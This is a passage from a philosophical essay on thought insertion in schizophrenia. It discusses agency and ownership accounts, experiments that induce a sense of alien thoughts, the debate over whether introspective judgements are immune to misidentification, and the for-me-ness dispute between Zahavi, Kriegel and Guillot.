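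The writer distinguishes the two by their independence and mentions neither sound nor a feeling of ownership, which fits agency theories. It also suggests that some of the puzzle about ownership depends on which word a patient chooses. Hearing someone else's voice doesn't seem paradoxical, but if the same patient calls the experience a thought, the report seems contradictory. About three-quarters of people with schizophrenia hear voices and only about a fifth report inserted thoughts, so if the experience is the same, most of them call it a voice.

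### López-Silva and the presence of another person

Pablo López-Silva starts from the other person in thought insertion, whereas accounts based on lost agency or lost ownership start from something missing and then have to explain how another person comes into it. According to *The future of phenomenological psychopathology* (Spencer, Broome and Stanghellini, 2024), he challenges the usual description of inserted thoughts as lacking agency and emphasises the social character of the experience, in which an external agent seems to place thoughts in the patient's head. He compares this experience with the way people perceive one another. In earlier work, which Wilkinson and Alderson-Day summarise, he treated thought insertion as a delusion and argued that the thought's content helps to explain why a patient comes to believe that someone inserted it.

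This approach fits Mellor's patient, who describes Andrews doing something to them. It fits Allison-Bolger's man much less well, because he disowned a thought without mentioning anybody. López-Silva could say that the man had only a vague sense of another agent, or that his case was of a different kind. The second reply seems more natural, but López-Silva would then have to give up the claim that every inserted thought has a social character.

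### Hypnosis and sham machines

Experimenters have tried to produce something similar in healthy people, and the work using hypnosis began with movement. Deeley, Walsh and colleagues (2013), in *Using Hypnotic Suggestion to Model Loss of Control and Awareness of Movements*, scanned the brains of 15 highly suggestible people while suggestions altered their control over their right hand's movements, or their awareness of them. The review *Elucidating unconscious processing with instrumental hypnosis* reports that when people felt less control, the connection between a brain area involved in planning movements and the primary motor area was weaker. When they were less aware of the movements, activity fell in the parietal lobe. So control and awareness seem to depend partly on different processes, at least for movement. However, being unaware that one's hand is moving is not the same as feeling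 that the hand belongs to someone else.

Walsh and colleagues (2015) extended the method to thoughts, using suggestions for automatic writing, in which people write without feeling that they are the source of the words. The suggestions lowered participants' ratings of both control and ownership. This experiment comes closest to the philosophical dispute, but the method can't easily settle it. If one suggestion reduces both experiences, we can't tell from the ratings whether the loss of one caused the loss of the other. Participants who accept the suggestion that a thought is someone else's may also infer that they neither own nor control it.

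In 2016, Jay Olson and colleagues told 60 participants that a brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. The scanner was fake, and the researchers used a conjuring trick to make it seem to work. Participants lay inside it and chose arbitrary numbers in two similar tasks. In one task, the machine appeared to guess the number they had chosen, and in the other, it appeared to make them choose it. Participants felt less control over their choices in the second task and took longer to make them, although the machine had no influence in either task. A second study gave the same results.

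Boing Boing's *Scientist uses magic (and psychology) to implant thoughts and read minds* (2016) collects some of the participants' descriptions. Several mentioned a force, or felt drawn to a number. One described a voice "dragging me from the number that already exists in my mind". The participants had control they didn't feel, the reverse of the illusory control that psychologists often find. But they describe an influence on their own choices, and the participant with the voice even distinguishes it from a number already in mind. On the clinical definitions, this is closer to influenced thinking than to thought insertion. Vaughan Bell, a clinical psychologist who wrote about the study for the British Psychological Society, describes its aim modestly, as finding a safe and temporary way to study one aspect of such symptoms.

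*When our thoughts are not our own* (Swiney and Sousa, 2013) describes a "Mind-to-Mind" procedure that makes it ambiguous who produced a particular thought. In a five-minute trial, 72% of participants mistook the source at least once. People can therefore misjudge who produced a thought without any damaged mechanism, if the situation gives them a reason to consider someone else. Patients have no such reason. Mellor's patient was looking at a garden, and nobody had suggested that Eamonn Andrews might be sending thoughts. The procedure shows how easily people attribute a thought to someone else once they consider the possibility, but it doesn't explain why patients consider it. It also measured only agency, so it can't show whether participants still felt that the thoughts were theirs.

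### A touch on the back

Serino, Pozeg and colleagues (2021), in *Thought consciousness and source monitoring depend on robotically controlled sensorimotor conflicts*, tried to induce the experience without telling people that a machine could control their thoughts. Participants pushed a robotic arm in front of them with a poking movement, and a second robot behind them made the same movement against their back. If the touch came at once, they tended to feel that they were touching themselves. If it came half a second late, some felt that another person was standing behind them. Serino and colleagues ran four experiments with about twenty people in each:

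1. Participants thought up some words and heard others while using the robot, and then took a memory test. People normally remember words better if they produced them. In those who felt a presence, the delay reduced this advantage from 2.33 to 1.53 on a standard measure of recognition.
2. Participants estimated how many words they had just produced. They guessed about 1.05 too few when the touch was immediate and 0.75 too few when it was late.
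3. A new group produced words for three minutes and then rated statements about their thinking. Agreement that the robot had influenced some of their thoughts rose from 1.89 to 3.33 with the delay. Ratings of two statements about thought insertion rose from 1.61 to 2.00 and from 1.67 to 2.50.
4. Participants did a demanding memory task that had nothing to do with who produced what. Their accuracy was about 92% with or without the delay, so the late touch had probably not just distracted people.

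The third experiment is the most relevant to thought insertion. The more strongly people felt a presence, the more they agreed that something was inserting or influencing their thoughts, as one would expect from López-Silva's emphasis on the other person. But the effects were mild, and the largest was on influence, and a thought can be influenced and still be one's own. A third statement about insertion, that "some outside force or person" was putting thoughts into their mind, showed no such effect. People may have agreed more with statements about the robot because a robot was prodding them.

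The other results are weaker evidence than they first appear. Serino and colleagues take the higher estimates in the second experiment to suggest that additional, alien-like thoughts had entered people's minds. But the late touch brought the estimates closer to the true number, so the participants could have been counting better. In the first experiment, among people who felt no presence, the memory advantage for their own words rose from 1.43 to 2.07 with the delay. A theory of how the robot disrupts the sense of self should explain that increase too. Serino and colleagues leave the roles of ownership and agency to future work and call for tests on patients who have the symptom.

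### From the report to the experience

Clinicians ask standard questions so that they can compare patients, but a question about other people's thoughts gives the patient a description to accept or reject. Someone struggling to describe a strange experience may accept it because they have no better one. Patients also speak figuratively. Mellor's patient says that Andrews treats their mind "like a screen", and "his thoughts" may be figurative too. The psychiatrist German Berrios went much further and called delusions "empty speech acts", whose content explains little. That seems too dismissive, given that one man stops to correct "thinking" to "receiving".

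Sofia Jeppsson defends a more moderate position, as Spencer and colleagues describe it. She warns against dismissing delusional experiences as inconceivable, but also thinks clinicians can be too quick to believe they understand them. She wants people with the condition to help interpret it. This would let someone ask Allison-Bolger's woman what "the feeling" was. But attending to an experience can change it. In *Phenomenology of Subjective Anomalous Experiences in People with Schizophrenia*, an interview study from 2026, all the patients said that their hallucinations felt more real when they paid more attention to them. If attention has a similar effect on inserted thoughts, a careful interview might make them seem more foreign than they were.

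Theorists also bring their own vocabulary. Sterzer and colleagues complain that commentators have almost universally assumed that disturbances of the self in schizophrenia consist in a "loss of a sense of mineness". Schneider himself described a feeling that what one is and does is under the direct influence of others. This is closer to a loss of agency, though his description also covers symptoms in which patients still regard their thoughts as their own.

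Wu (2023) raises a more general objection to some philosophers' inference from what patients say to a lack of mineness in their experiences, and from there to its presence in ordinary experiences. According to *Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness*, Wu holds that such reports need careful handling and don't justify inferring that mineness is present in the experience itself or absent from it. A patient who says "this doesn't feel like mine" may lack a feeling that other people have. But the patient may instead have an extra feeling of strangeness, or may have noticed only that the thought came at an odd time of day. Healthy people who say that their thoughts feel like theirs may mean only that they have never had a reason to doubt whose thoughts they are.

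Wu's caution applies both to Martin and Pacherie, who can't infer a lost feeling of ownership directly from "not mine", and to Gallagher, who can't infer a preserved one directly from "my mind". *Against an Epistemic Argument for Mineness* allows that such criticisms are not decisive, and there may be a way to defend the inference. Doctors rely on reports of pain, after all. But they can usually check those reports against an injury or what the patient does, and there is much less to check a report of an inserted thought against.

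People can also give sincere reasons for a state of mind they were never in. In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues used another sham machine to give participants false feedback about their attitudes. Around 80% rationalised the feedback. Participants' attitudes shifted towards it, but the amount they donated did not change. A patient's explanation of why a thought isn't theirs could likewise be sincere and detailed but have little to do with what made the thought seem foreign.

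### Data that would separate the accounts

Better evidence could start with comparisons within the same patient. The objection about the tune in the head relies on how tunes seem to people who don't have thought insertion. Researchers could ask patients about their inserted thoughts, tunes and influenced thoughts soon after each occurs. They could begin with an open question and only later ask separately whether the patient was producing the thought and whether it was the patient's own. If tunes and inserted thoughts scored equally low on production but differed on ownership, Gallagher would need some other difference in agency to explain why only one of them seems foreign. If the two ratings always fell together, defenders of the ownership view would lose their main reason for separating ownership from production. Wu's doubt would still apply to each rating, but a stable pattern across several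 kinds of thought would be harder to explain away than one remark.

An experiment could also separate what prompts a thought from whether the patient can anticipate it. Suppose that a striking picture appears on a screen at an unpredictable moment and sets off a thought. Martin and Pacherie should expect the patient to own this thought, since its prompt is conspicuous. Gallagher should expect the thought to be more likely to seem inserted, if ownership depends on feeling a thought coming. Faint pictures shown at regular intervals would reverse the two predictions. Inserted thoughts come only now and then, so the researchers would need many trials with patients who have them often. Gallagher could also reply that his account concerns a breakdown of anticipation itself, which a surprising picture need not cause.

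The memory test that Serino and colleagues used could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what patients mean by "mine". If patients later recognised the words of their inserted thoughts as well as words they had deliberately produced, and better than words they had heard, some part of their memory would have encoded the thoughts as self-produced. That would suggest the fault lies in how patients experience or judge the thoughts afterwards. If they recognised the inserted words no better than heard ones, it would be more likely that they had failed early on to register producing the thoughts. However, patients may remember inserted thoughts unusually well just because they are upsetting.

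Timing would help to test López-Silva's proposal. On Martin and Pacherie's account, the patient finds an author for the thought only after the experience. If López-Silva is right that the experience is itself social, the other person should be part of it from the start. A device that prompted patients at random moments to describe what was in their mind might catch some inserted thoughts early enough to show whether this is so. On Martin and Pacherie's account, the man who said only "I don't think that was mine" had not yet looked for an author, while on López-Silva's he may have had a different experience from the patient who named Eamonn Andrews.

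## Whether introspection can show that someone is thinking without showing who

Coliva's defence of the immunity thesis covers only de re misidentification, in which someone falsely believes that one particular thing is another. In 1999 James Pryor described another way of being wrong about which thing has a property, and it seems to involve no such belief. In his example, I smell a skunk and see several animals in my garden. None of them has a skunk's white stripes, but I believe some skunks lack stripes. I go closer, sniff, and decide the smallest animal is a skunk. There are several skunks in the garden, but the smallest animal isn't one of them.

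Pryor calls this which-object misidentification. The smell gives me good reason to believe there is a skunk in the garden, but I can't tell from it which animal is a skunk. He contrasts this with seeing a man in a blue coat carrying a gun and mistaking him for Sam. In that case, I know something about a particular man and mistake him for another. In the garden, I know nothing about any particular skunk, so there is no skunk that I could have mistaken the small animal for.

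If introspection can leave a similar gap, a patient might have good reason to believe that someone is thinking *T* but be wrong about who it is, without having mistaken one person for another. Coliva's defence would not address this kind of error.

### Is it a separate kind of mistake?

Coliva has argued that the mistake in Pryor's skunk example rests on a false identity belief, just like "that man is Sam". On her view, I decide that the small animal is a skunk because I believe that it is the one causing the smell. McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, replies that she has changed the example. To think about "the one causing the smell", I would have to suppose that only one animal was causing it. The smell gives me no reason to suppose this, and in Pryor's story there are several skunks.

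McGlynn also defends a case of Crispin Wright's. A man lost in the desert finds footprints about the size of his own and concludes that he is going round in circles, but someone else made them. McGlynn thinks the man simply infers the most likely explanation, since few other people would be walking there. This case is less persuasive than the skunk case, because "these are my footprints" is hard to distinguish from "I am the person who made these footprints", which is an identity belief.

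Seeger argues in *Which-Object Misidentification* that Pryor's definitions, on their most natural reading, conflict with his claim that a judgement immune to which-object misidentification is also immune to de re misidentification. On that reading, no mistake can be of both kinds. Taking the gunman for Sam would be a de re error but not a which-object error, so a judgement could be immune to which-object errors and still be open to this mistake. Seeger proposes a broader definition, on which de re misidentification is one form of which-object misidentification. If we adopt it, the immunity thesis has to exclude every which-object error, but Coliva has excluded only those that rest on a false identity belief.

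The patient's claim about Andrews looks very similar to the claim about the skunk. The patient is aware of *T*, has reason to think that somebody is thinking it, and picks the wrong person. McGlynn adds that a judgement can go wrong in this way and still be true. The small animal might be a stripeless skunk that had contributed nothing to the smell, in which case I would be right by luck. Similarly, Andrews might be thinking the same thing as the patient. The patient would still have no good claim to know this, because their awareness of *T* has nothing to do with what Andrews is thinking.

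But the immunity thesis concerns people's judgments about themselves, and nobody claims that introspection protects us from error about other people, such as television presenters. The relevant part of the patient's report is therefore "not mine". This makes the skunk example an imperfect model, because in it I wrongly say that something is a skunk, whereas the patient wrongly denies being the thinker.

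For this reason Hu (2017), in *The Epistemology of Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, uses a different example, which Palmira retells. A visitor arrives at Yellowstone National Park with reasonable but mistaken grounds for thinking it lies outside the Rocky Mountains. He judges "this place is not in the Rocky Mountains", and a friend tells him he is standing in them. The visitor knows that something lies in the Rockies but wrongly denies that this place does. In Hu's view, patients also make a which-object error, which disproves the immunity thesis.

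### How to test for a gap

Pryor looks for misidentification by asking what happens to my grounds when I learn something new. It isn't enough to notice that "that animal is a skunk" is false, since I might have been wrong about what a skunk is. In Palmira's version of the story, my friend Gustav told me that some skunks have no stripes. Then Alice tells me that Gustav is unreliable about what animals look like. I no longer have good reason to think that the small animal is a skunk, but my reason for thinking that there is a skunk nearby is as good as before, because it came from the smell.

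A judgement of the form "*a* is F" or "*a* is not F" is open to misidentification if new evidence could undercut the grounds' support for that judgement without undercutting their support for "something is F". If no evidence could do this, the judgement is immune.

The new evidence must only undercut my original reason. Alice takes away my reason for thinking that the small animal is a skunk, but she gives me no reason to think that it isn't one or that anything else is. If she had said, "No, the skunk is behind the shed," I would still believe that there was a skunk in the garden, but perhaps only because she had told me so.

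Joel Smith used evidence of this second sort to argue that, by this test, nearly every introspective judgement is vulnerable. Suppose I judge that I see a barn, and a reliable informant tells me that someone else is seeing a barn and that this is causing my visual impression. I then claim only that someone sees a barn. As McGlynn points out, this shows nothing about my original grounds, because the informant told me that someone sees a barn.

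The Yellowstone story has the same defect, because the friend tells the visitor outright that he is in the Rockies instead of undercutting his grounds. But a revised version shows that a mistaken denial can pass the test. Suppose the visitor has a map that shows the mountains correctly but puts the park in the wrong place, and the friend says only that the mapmaker was careless about parks. The visitor then loses his reason for saying that this place is outside the Rockies but keeps his reason for saying that something is inside them.

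### A patient who believes the doctor

Hu's counterexample applies this to thought insertion. Mellor's patient is aware of *T* and denies having formed it. A doctor explains that the patient's illness causes hallucinations, and the patient believes this. The patient can still say what *T* is about, and doesn't take seriously the idea that there could be thinking without a thinker, which goes back to the eighteenth-century writer Georg Christoph Lichtenberg. So the patient still has reason to believe that someone formed *T*.

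The case is stronger if the doctor is more precise. "Hallucinatory effects" might cast doubt on everything the patient finds by introspection, including whether *T* occurred at all. Suppose instead that the doctor says, "You are quite right about which thoughts are going through your mind, but your impression of who formed them is unreliable." The argument then goes as follows:

1. By introspection, the patient is aware of *T* and has the impression of not having formed it.
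2. On these grounds, the patient judges "I did not form *T*" and "someone formed *T*".
3. The doctor's warning undercuts the grounds for "I did not form *T*".
4. It leaves intact the grounds for "someone formed *T*".
5. In fact the patient formed *T*.

If every step is right, introspection gives the patient reason to believe that someone formed the thought without settling who, just as the smell gives reason to believe that there is a skunk without settling which animal it is. For the example to work, the doctor can't tell the patient "these thoughts are your own", as most doctors would. Palmira considers a version like that, adapted from Smith, and rejects it because the doctor would then give the patient a new reason to believe that the thought had an author.

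Palmira sets three conditions on any counterexample of this sort:

- **The grounds must be the same.** The patient must base "I did not form *T*" and "someone formed *T*" on the same introspective grounds and nothing else, since the immunity thesis covers only judgements from introspection alone.
- **The grounds must be of the ordinary type.** They must be impressions of a thought passing through one's mind, which the patient could not tell apart from the impressions that support correct judgements.
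- **There must be a gap.** It must be possible to undercut these grounds for "I did not form *T*" and leave them intact for "someone formed *T*".

The condition about ordinary grounds is questionable. If inserted thoughts gave patients exactly the same impression as their other thoughts, it is hard to see why patients would disown them, and the woman in Allison-Bolger's material said that "the feeling isn't the same". The immunity thesis is also supposed to hold for every introspective judgement, including those based on peculiar impressions. But Palmira accepts that Hu's case meets this condition, so his objection has to rest on the other two conditions.

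### Palmira's reply

The objection is that if the patient's introspection is unreliable, as the doctor warns, it is unclear why the patient should still accept "someone formed *T*". "Andrews formed *T*" entails "someone formed *T*", but this doesn't show that the patient can keep the second belief after giving up the first, and some patients name nobody. Palmira concludes that Hu's case depends on the patient's belief that thoughts have authors, because without it the patient has only *T* and can't reason that it must have come from someone.

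Palmira then asks what part this belief plays. If it is among the patient's grounds, the patient isn't relying on introspection alone, and the case fails the condition that the grounds be the same. But the patient might instead take the belief for granted, as a background presupposition, without reasoning from it. Palmira thinks this is more plausible, because a patient who had to explain "I did not form *T*" would be unlikely to mention a general principle about thoughts.

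His answer to this version draws on a dispute about perception. When I see my hand and believe that there is a hand in front of me, I take for granted that there is an external world. Liberals about warrant, such as Pryor, hold that seeing the hand gives me good reason for my belief as long as I have no reason to doubt that the world exists. Conservatives, such as Wright, hold that seeing the hand supports my belief only if I am already entitled to trust that the world exists, though I needn't have collected evidence for it. On the conservative view, I therefore can't use my hand to prove that there is an external world.

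In the patient's case, "thoughts have authors" takes the place of the external world. Together with the existence of *T*, it entails that someone formed *T*. So on the conservative view, Palmira argues, the patient must be entitled to believe that someone formed *T* before introspection can support any judgement about who did. Introspection therefore can't support "someone formed *T*", and the two judgements have different grounds. The counterexample works only if liberalism is true. Palmira thinks a counterexample should not depend on a disputed theory, and he compares this one unfavourably with Edmund Gettier's cases against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which people with very different theories accept.

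This reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose I am entitled to assume that letters have senders. I still have no reason to believe that someone sent a letter to this house until I see one on the mat. Seeing it is then part of my reason, even though I also rely on that assumption. Similarly, the patient might be entitled to assume that thoughts have authors, but unless the patient were aware of *T*, they would have no reason to believe that someone formed it. Palmira anticipates something like this and answers that the awareness only puts the patient in a position to have the warrant and doesn't contribute to it, but that seems wrong, at least for the letter.

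The appeal to neutrality doesn't successfully defend the thesis either. Gettier made assumptions too, for instance that a person can be justified in believing something false. And Palmira concedes in a note that patients do misidentify themselves if liberalism is true. So even if the letter is a bad comparison, his reply could show at most that nobody has yet refuted the thesis to everyone's satisfaction. Liberalism is widely held, and anyone who accepts it would have to give up the thesis or find another fault in the case.

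Hu's argument has a fault, because every step of the case concerns who *formed* *T*. If "I am thinking *T*" means only that I am having *T*, the doctor would need to leave the patient with reason to believe that someone was having *T* but no reason to believe that it was the patient. It is hard to imagine what the doctor could say to do this, since the patient's only reason for thinking that anyone is having *T* is that it has occurred in the patient's own mind. Like Campbell's argument, Hu's therefore threatens the immunity thesis only if thinking a thought includes forming it.

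### Wrongly disowning a thought

De Vignemont objects that patients only disown their own thoughts and never claim someone else's. In her terms, they make false negatives, failing to ascribe to themselves a property they have, while immunity rules out only false positives, in which people ascribe to themselves a property that someone else has. This objection applies even to judgements about who formed a thought.

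Palmira answers that a mistaken denial can also be a misidentification, and bases this on the Yellowstone case. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether he is right. If a witness at an identity parade says "it wasn't number five" when it was, she is wrong about who did it, but we might hesitate to say that she has misidentified anybody unless she picks out someone else.

Salje (2016), in *The Subjective Perspective in Introspection*, explains why philosophers disagree about this. They have defined immunity in two ways that are easy to confuse:

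- **The modal definition.** It is impossible to know, on certain grounds, that someone has a property and go wrong only by misidentifying oneself as the person who has it.
- **The constitutive definition.** Knowing on those grounds that someone has the property simply *is* knowing that one has it oneself.

Evans had the constitutive definition in mind when he wrote that some ways of knowing about ourselves leave "no gap" between the two pieces of knowledge. The usual test for immunity, whether it makes sense to ask "someone is in pain, but is it me?", also fits this definition. Thought insertion is a counterexample on the constitutive definition, because patients know that someone is thinking *T* but fail to recognise that they are the one thinking it. It isn't a counterexample on the modal definition, because patients never wrongly claim a thought as their own.

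Philosophers care about immunity because it seems to show that introspection presents me to myself as myself, rather than as someone I must first recognise. Salje prefers the modal definition for this reason. If I could introspect somebody else's thought and take it for mine, I would evidently have been recognising myself all along, and sometimes getting it wrong. A false negative would not show this, because self-deception, trauma, a powerful drug or brain damage might stop me from ascribing a thought to myself even though introspection had given me everything I needed to do so.

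Salje concludes that philosophers should stop treating false positives and false negatives as a single error, and that they should claim less for immunity. In her view, immunity shows only that introspection presents people to themselves as themselves when nothing interferes. She also rejects the suggestion that if patients have to identify the thinker, the rest of us must be doing it too without noticing. Anyone who ascribes an introspected thought to another person needs some step that leads to that person, but it doesn't follow that people need a similar step to ascribe their thoughts to themselves.

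Her corrections are convincing, but they don't fully answer Hu. In the examples of interference, people have good grounds for ascribing a thought to themselves and fail to use them. Hu claims that the grounds themselves leave open who formed the thought. If so, they could also lead to a false positive, even in someone without any illness. Suppose the surgeon who made "the grass looks cool" run through my mind had also chosen the words. I might well assume that I had formed the thought. A warning that surgeons sometimes do this would undercut my reason for thinking I had formed it, but I could still suppose that *somebody* had. One can object that the surgeon caused the thought but didn't form it. But for anyone who accepts that a person can form a thought in another's mind, my assumption is a false positive, and the distinction between the two errors no longer protects the thesis.

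### Ordinary awareness with something added

Hu also assumes that introspection gives the patient only the presence of *T* and an impression of not having formed it. Parrott (2014), in *Thought Insertion and Immunity to Error of Misidentification*, rejects this description. He thinks patients are aware of themselves thinking the thought, exactly as other people are aware of thinking theirs, but that an additional feeling alienates them from this awareness.

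Parrott compares thought insertion with the Capgras delusion, in which people believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. On a well-known account of Capgras, they can see that the face looks right, but the experience of seeing it is so odd that they look for an explanation. The additional feeling in thought insertion might be a false alarm from the brain's system for predicting its own input. In his later paper, Parrott adds that a delusional pattern of thinking then leads the patient from the odd experience to the belief that something else is inserting thoughts.

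This changes what the patient should conclude after believing the doctor. On Hu's description, the patient ends up thinking "someone formed this, but I can't tell who". On Parrott's, the patient was aware of thinking *T* all along, and the odd feeling was the only reason to deny it. Once the doctor has explained the feeling as a symptom, the patient should conclude "I was thinking it". The awareness that supports "someone was thinking *T*" also supports "I was thinking *T*". The belief that Andrews is responsible comes from the patient's reasoning about the experience, which the immunity thesis doesn't cover.

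Parrott thinks his account also explains why patients are often ambivalent. We would expect the woman in Allison-Bolger's collection to waver as she did if she had ordinary awareness of the thought and something was interfering with it. But a patient who had lost a feeling of ownership might say much the same. Patients' reports about past inserted thoughts, given once they accept that they were ill, would be more informative. It would favour Parrott if they remember having thought them, and Hu if they only infer that the thoughts must have been theirs because they could not have been anyone else's.

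### How "I" gets its reference

Even if no counterexample works, it would be good to know why. García-Carpintero, in *De se thoughts and immunity to error through misidentification* (2018), argues that Evans's appeal to the absence of identification isn't enough, and that an explanation needs an account of what it is to think about oneself in the first person. Palmira offers such an account, although the two disagree about whether thought insertion refutes the thesis.

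He starts from the widely accepted rule that "I" refers to the thinker of this thought. The rule is incomplete in two ways. It doesn't say how "this" picks out a thought, and "thinker" could mean either the person who forms the thought or the person who receives it, in the sense of being introspectively aware of it. Palmira completes the rule and derives immunity from it:

1. There is something it is like to have a conscious thought, and this is part of the introspective impression I have of it. So when I attend to the impression, I can't fail to pick out the thought I am having.
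2. Patients deny having formed their inserted thoughts but still use "I" competently. So "I" can't mean the person who formed the thought, and must mean the person who receives it.
3. When I make a judgement by introspection, "I" therefore refers to whoever has the introspective impression of the thought.
4. So an impression that supports "someone is receiving this thought" must also support "I am receiving this thought".

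The first step relies on the disputed view that an experience can be part of one's introspective awareness of it. Palmira allows that introspection can still go wrong. Someone looking at a speckled hen, for example, may not be able to tell by introspection whether it seems to have 47 speckles or 48. But he claims that what it is like to have a thought is simple enough to be safe from such errors.

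One attraction of the explanation is that it makes immunity depend on a judgement's grounds. "I" refers to the same person in "I have a broken arm" and "I am thinking". But when I look at an arm in a tangle of bodies, what I see doesn't help make "I" refer to me, so it can leave open whose arm it is. An introspective impression does help make "I" refer to me, so it can't leave open who has the thought.

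Palmira also uses the explanation against Hu. It shows how introspection could support "someone is receiving *T*", but not how it could support "someone formed *T*". Introspection could support both only for unrelated reasons, which he finds implausible. He concludes that patients refer to themselves correctly but are wrong about a property, namely whether they formed the thought. Garry Young reached a similar conclusion, which Humpston, in *Privileged Access and the Agent in Thought Insertion*, describes as the view that patients make an error of "mispredication".

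This argument proves less than Palmira needs. It isn't odd for one faculty to support different judgements for different reasons, as sight does when it shows me both that a cup is red and that it is within reach. The skunk case is also a which-object misidentification, because the smell supports "there is a skunk here" without showing which animal it is, even though it is equally true that I am pointing at the right animal and am wrong only about whether it is a skunk. So diagnosing mispredication can't replace the argument that introspection fails to support "someone formed *T*".

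The second step also has a problem. According to the rule, "I" refers to the thinker of the thought in which "I" occurs. When Mellor's patient judges "I did not form *T*", "I" occurs in that judgement, not in *T*. The patient disowns *T* but doesn't doubt that he formed the judgement. So "I" could refer to the person who forms the thought in which it occurs, and the patient would still be using it competently. Palmira needs some other reason to prefer the receiver to the author, and thought insertion doesn't provide one, because patients don't say that their complaints about inserted thoughts are also inserted.

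## Whether inserted thoughts lack for-me-ness

Palmira and Hu disagree about judgements, but a thought could lack for-me-ness whether or not anyone makes a judgement about it, so the argument against universal for-me-ness has to be assessed separately. Most of the dispute over that argument is about its premise that an experience present to someone as not theirs lacks for-me-ness. Whether that premise is true depends on what for-me-ness is.

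### What Zahavi and Kriegel claim

If I see an apple and then remember a banana, the two experiences have different objects, and seeing is a different act from remembering. Zahavi and Kriegel (2015), in *For-Me-Ness*, hold that the experiences still have something in common, because in both cases it is *for me* that the experience is like something. On their view, an experience's being for me is part of what it is like to have it. This is a stronger claim than the trivial one that every experience needs a subject and that mine occur in me.

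For-me-ness belongs to how a person experiences things and isn't an extra sensation, so its defenders can accept David Hume's report that he looked within himself and found heat and cold, love and hatred, but never a self. The way to grasp for-me-ness is to compare, for example, the smell of mint with the taste of lemon and notice what doesn't change. It doesn't require thinking about oneself, so an animal with no concept of itself can have it.

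Zahavi and Kriegel can't point to for-me-ness as one points to a taste, so they need other reasons for believing in it. One is that people can easily report their experiences. If someone knocks on my office door, it may be news to me that somebody is there, but not further news that I am having an experience of someone knocking. I could report the experience at once. Zahavi and Kriegel explain this by saying that I was already aware of the experience in having it. Joseph Schear suggested instead that I merely have a standing capacity to become aware of it. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that capacities need a basis, as a vase is fragile because it is made of thin glass, and that for-me-ness is the basis of this one.

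They distinguish the claim that all conscious states have for-me-ness from the weaker claim that some do, and they defend the stronger claim. Thought insertion threatens only the stronger claim, because a single conscious thought without for-me-ness would refute it.

### Metzinger, Lane and López-Silva

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that patients with thought insertion are conscious of thoughts for which they have no sense of agency or ownership. He concluded that mineness isn't a necessary part of experience. His argument assumes that patients who sincerely say a thought isn't theirs are describing their experience accurately.

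Timothy Lane reached a similar conclusion in 2012 by distinguishing "hosting" a thought from "owning" it. My mind hosts a thought if I have it and am conscious of it, and in Lane's view this leaves open whether I experience the thought as mine. Lane allows that patients keep a first-person perspective, but only in a trivial sense, that of the geometry of vision, in which things look near or far and left or right relative to the viewer. Zahavi and Kriegel agree that such geometry has nothing to do with for-me-ness. They think patients keep something more, because an inserted thought is present to the patient in a way it isn't to anyone else. They seem right at least that the patient's perspective on the thought isn't geometrical, since Mellor's patient doesn't see *T* from an angle.

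In his 2017 version, López-Silva concedes that inserted thoughts have for-me-ness, since patients have direct access to them, but denies that they have mineness, since patients aren't aware of them as their own. He takes this as evidence that mineness matters little to whether a state is conscious. His position is contradictory if "for-me-ness" and "mineness" name the same feature, as they do for Zahavi and Kriegel, and consistent if they name different features, but then it may not be an objection to Zahavi and Kriegel.

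### Guillot's three kinds of awareness

Guillot argues that philosophers have used a large family of expressions for the subjective side of experience as if they all meant the same, when they cover at least three things. Take the experience of stroking a cat and feeling its silky fur:

- **For-me-ness** is my awareness of the experience, which I have simply by undergoing it and which nobody else can have.
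- **Me-ness** is my awareness of myself in having the experience.
- **Mineness** is my awareness of the experience as my own.

She distinguishes them by writing each as a relation. If *s* is the subject and *x* the experience, for-me-ness has the form R₁(*s*, *x*), me-ness has the form R₂(*s*, *s*), and mineness has the form R₃(*s*, [R₁(*s*, *x*)]). For-me-ness relates me to an experience, me-ness relates me to myself, and mineness relates me to the *fact* that the experience is for me.

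People can stand in a relation without being aware that they do. When I see a table, I am aware of the table, but it doesn't follow that I am aware of myself or of my seeing it. Guillot sees no reason to assume that experiences differ from tables in this way. So for-me-ness, as philosophers usually introduce it, entails neither me-ness nor mineness, and inferring one of the three from another requires a further argument.

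Zahavi identifies the most basic kind of self with the first-personal character of experience. If that is what I am, then in being aware of an experience I am aware of myself. Guillot allows that for-me-ness would then arguably involve me-ness. But she points out that this theory of the self is contested and conflicts with the ordinary view that people have experiences and continue to exist after those experiences end. She also doubts that mineness would follow, since it is unclear how I could own an experience that I was identical with.

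Guillot's distinctions neatly describe Mellor's patient. The patient can report *T* directly, without asking Andrews or observing anything, so *T* has for-me-ness. The patient also says "I" and "my mind" in the usual way, which she takes as a sign of me-ness. But *T* lacks mineness, since the patient isn't aware of it as their own. Both halves of the report can then be accurate, because the thoughts are there for the patient but don't seem to be the patient's.

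If this is right, the argument against universal for-me-ness fails, because a thought that is present to a patient as not theirs must still have for-me-ness. It can't be present to the patient *as* anything unless it is present to the patient.

Guillot claims only that this description of thought insertion is coherent, which is enough to show that for-me-ness and mineness are different properties. Her evidence that patients keep me-ness is thin. Patients report the experience afterwards, in a language that makes it hard to describe one's own mind without the first person, so their use of "I" is weak evidence that they were aware of themselves while having *T*.

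### How much of this is a dispute about words

Zahavi (2018), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, replies that Guillot has refuted a view he never held. He uses "mineness" and "for-me-ness" interchangeably. He agrees that patients may lack mineness in Guillot and López-Silva's sense, and that for-me-ness doesn't entail it. Since Guillot and López-Silva also think that inserted thoughts have for-me-ness, he wonders what they are objecting to.

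He has a point about thought insertion. All three philosophers hold that *T* is present to the patient in a way it is to nobody else, and that the patient isn't aware of it as their own. They still disagree about whether for-me-ness amounts to self-awareness. Guillot says it doesn't, because being aware of an experience isn't the same as being aware of oneself. Zahavi answers that "self-awareness" can also mean the awareness of itself that a conscious experience involves, and that philosophers from several traditions have used the term this way.

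He also argues that such awareness must come before reflection and can't depend on it. When I reflect on an experience, I make it an object, and an object is something I distinguish from the subject considering it. I could therefore never learn from reflection alone that the experience is mine. To recognise it as mine, I would already have to be acquainted with it in some other way, and if that acquaintance were a further act of reflection, the same problem would arise.

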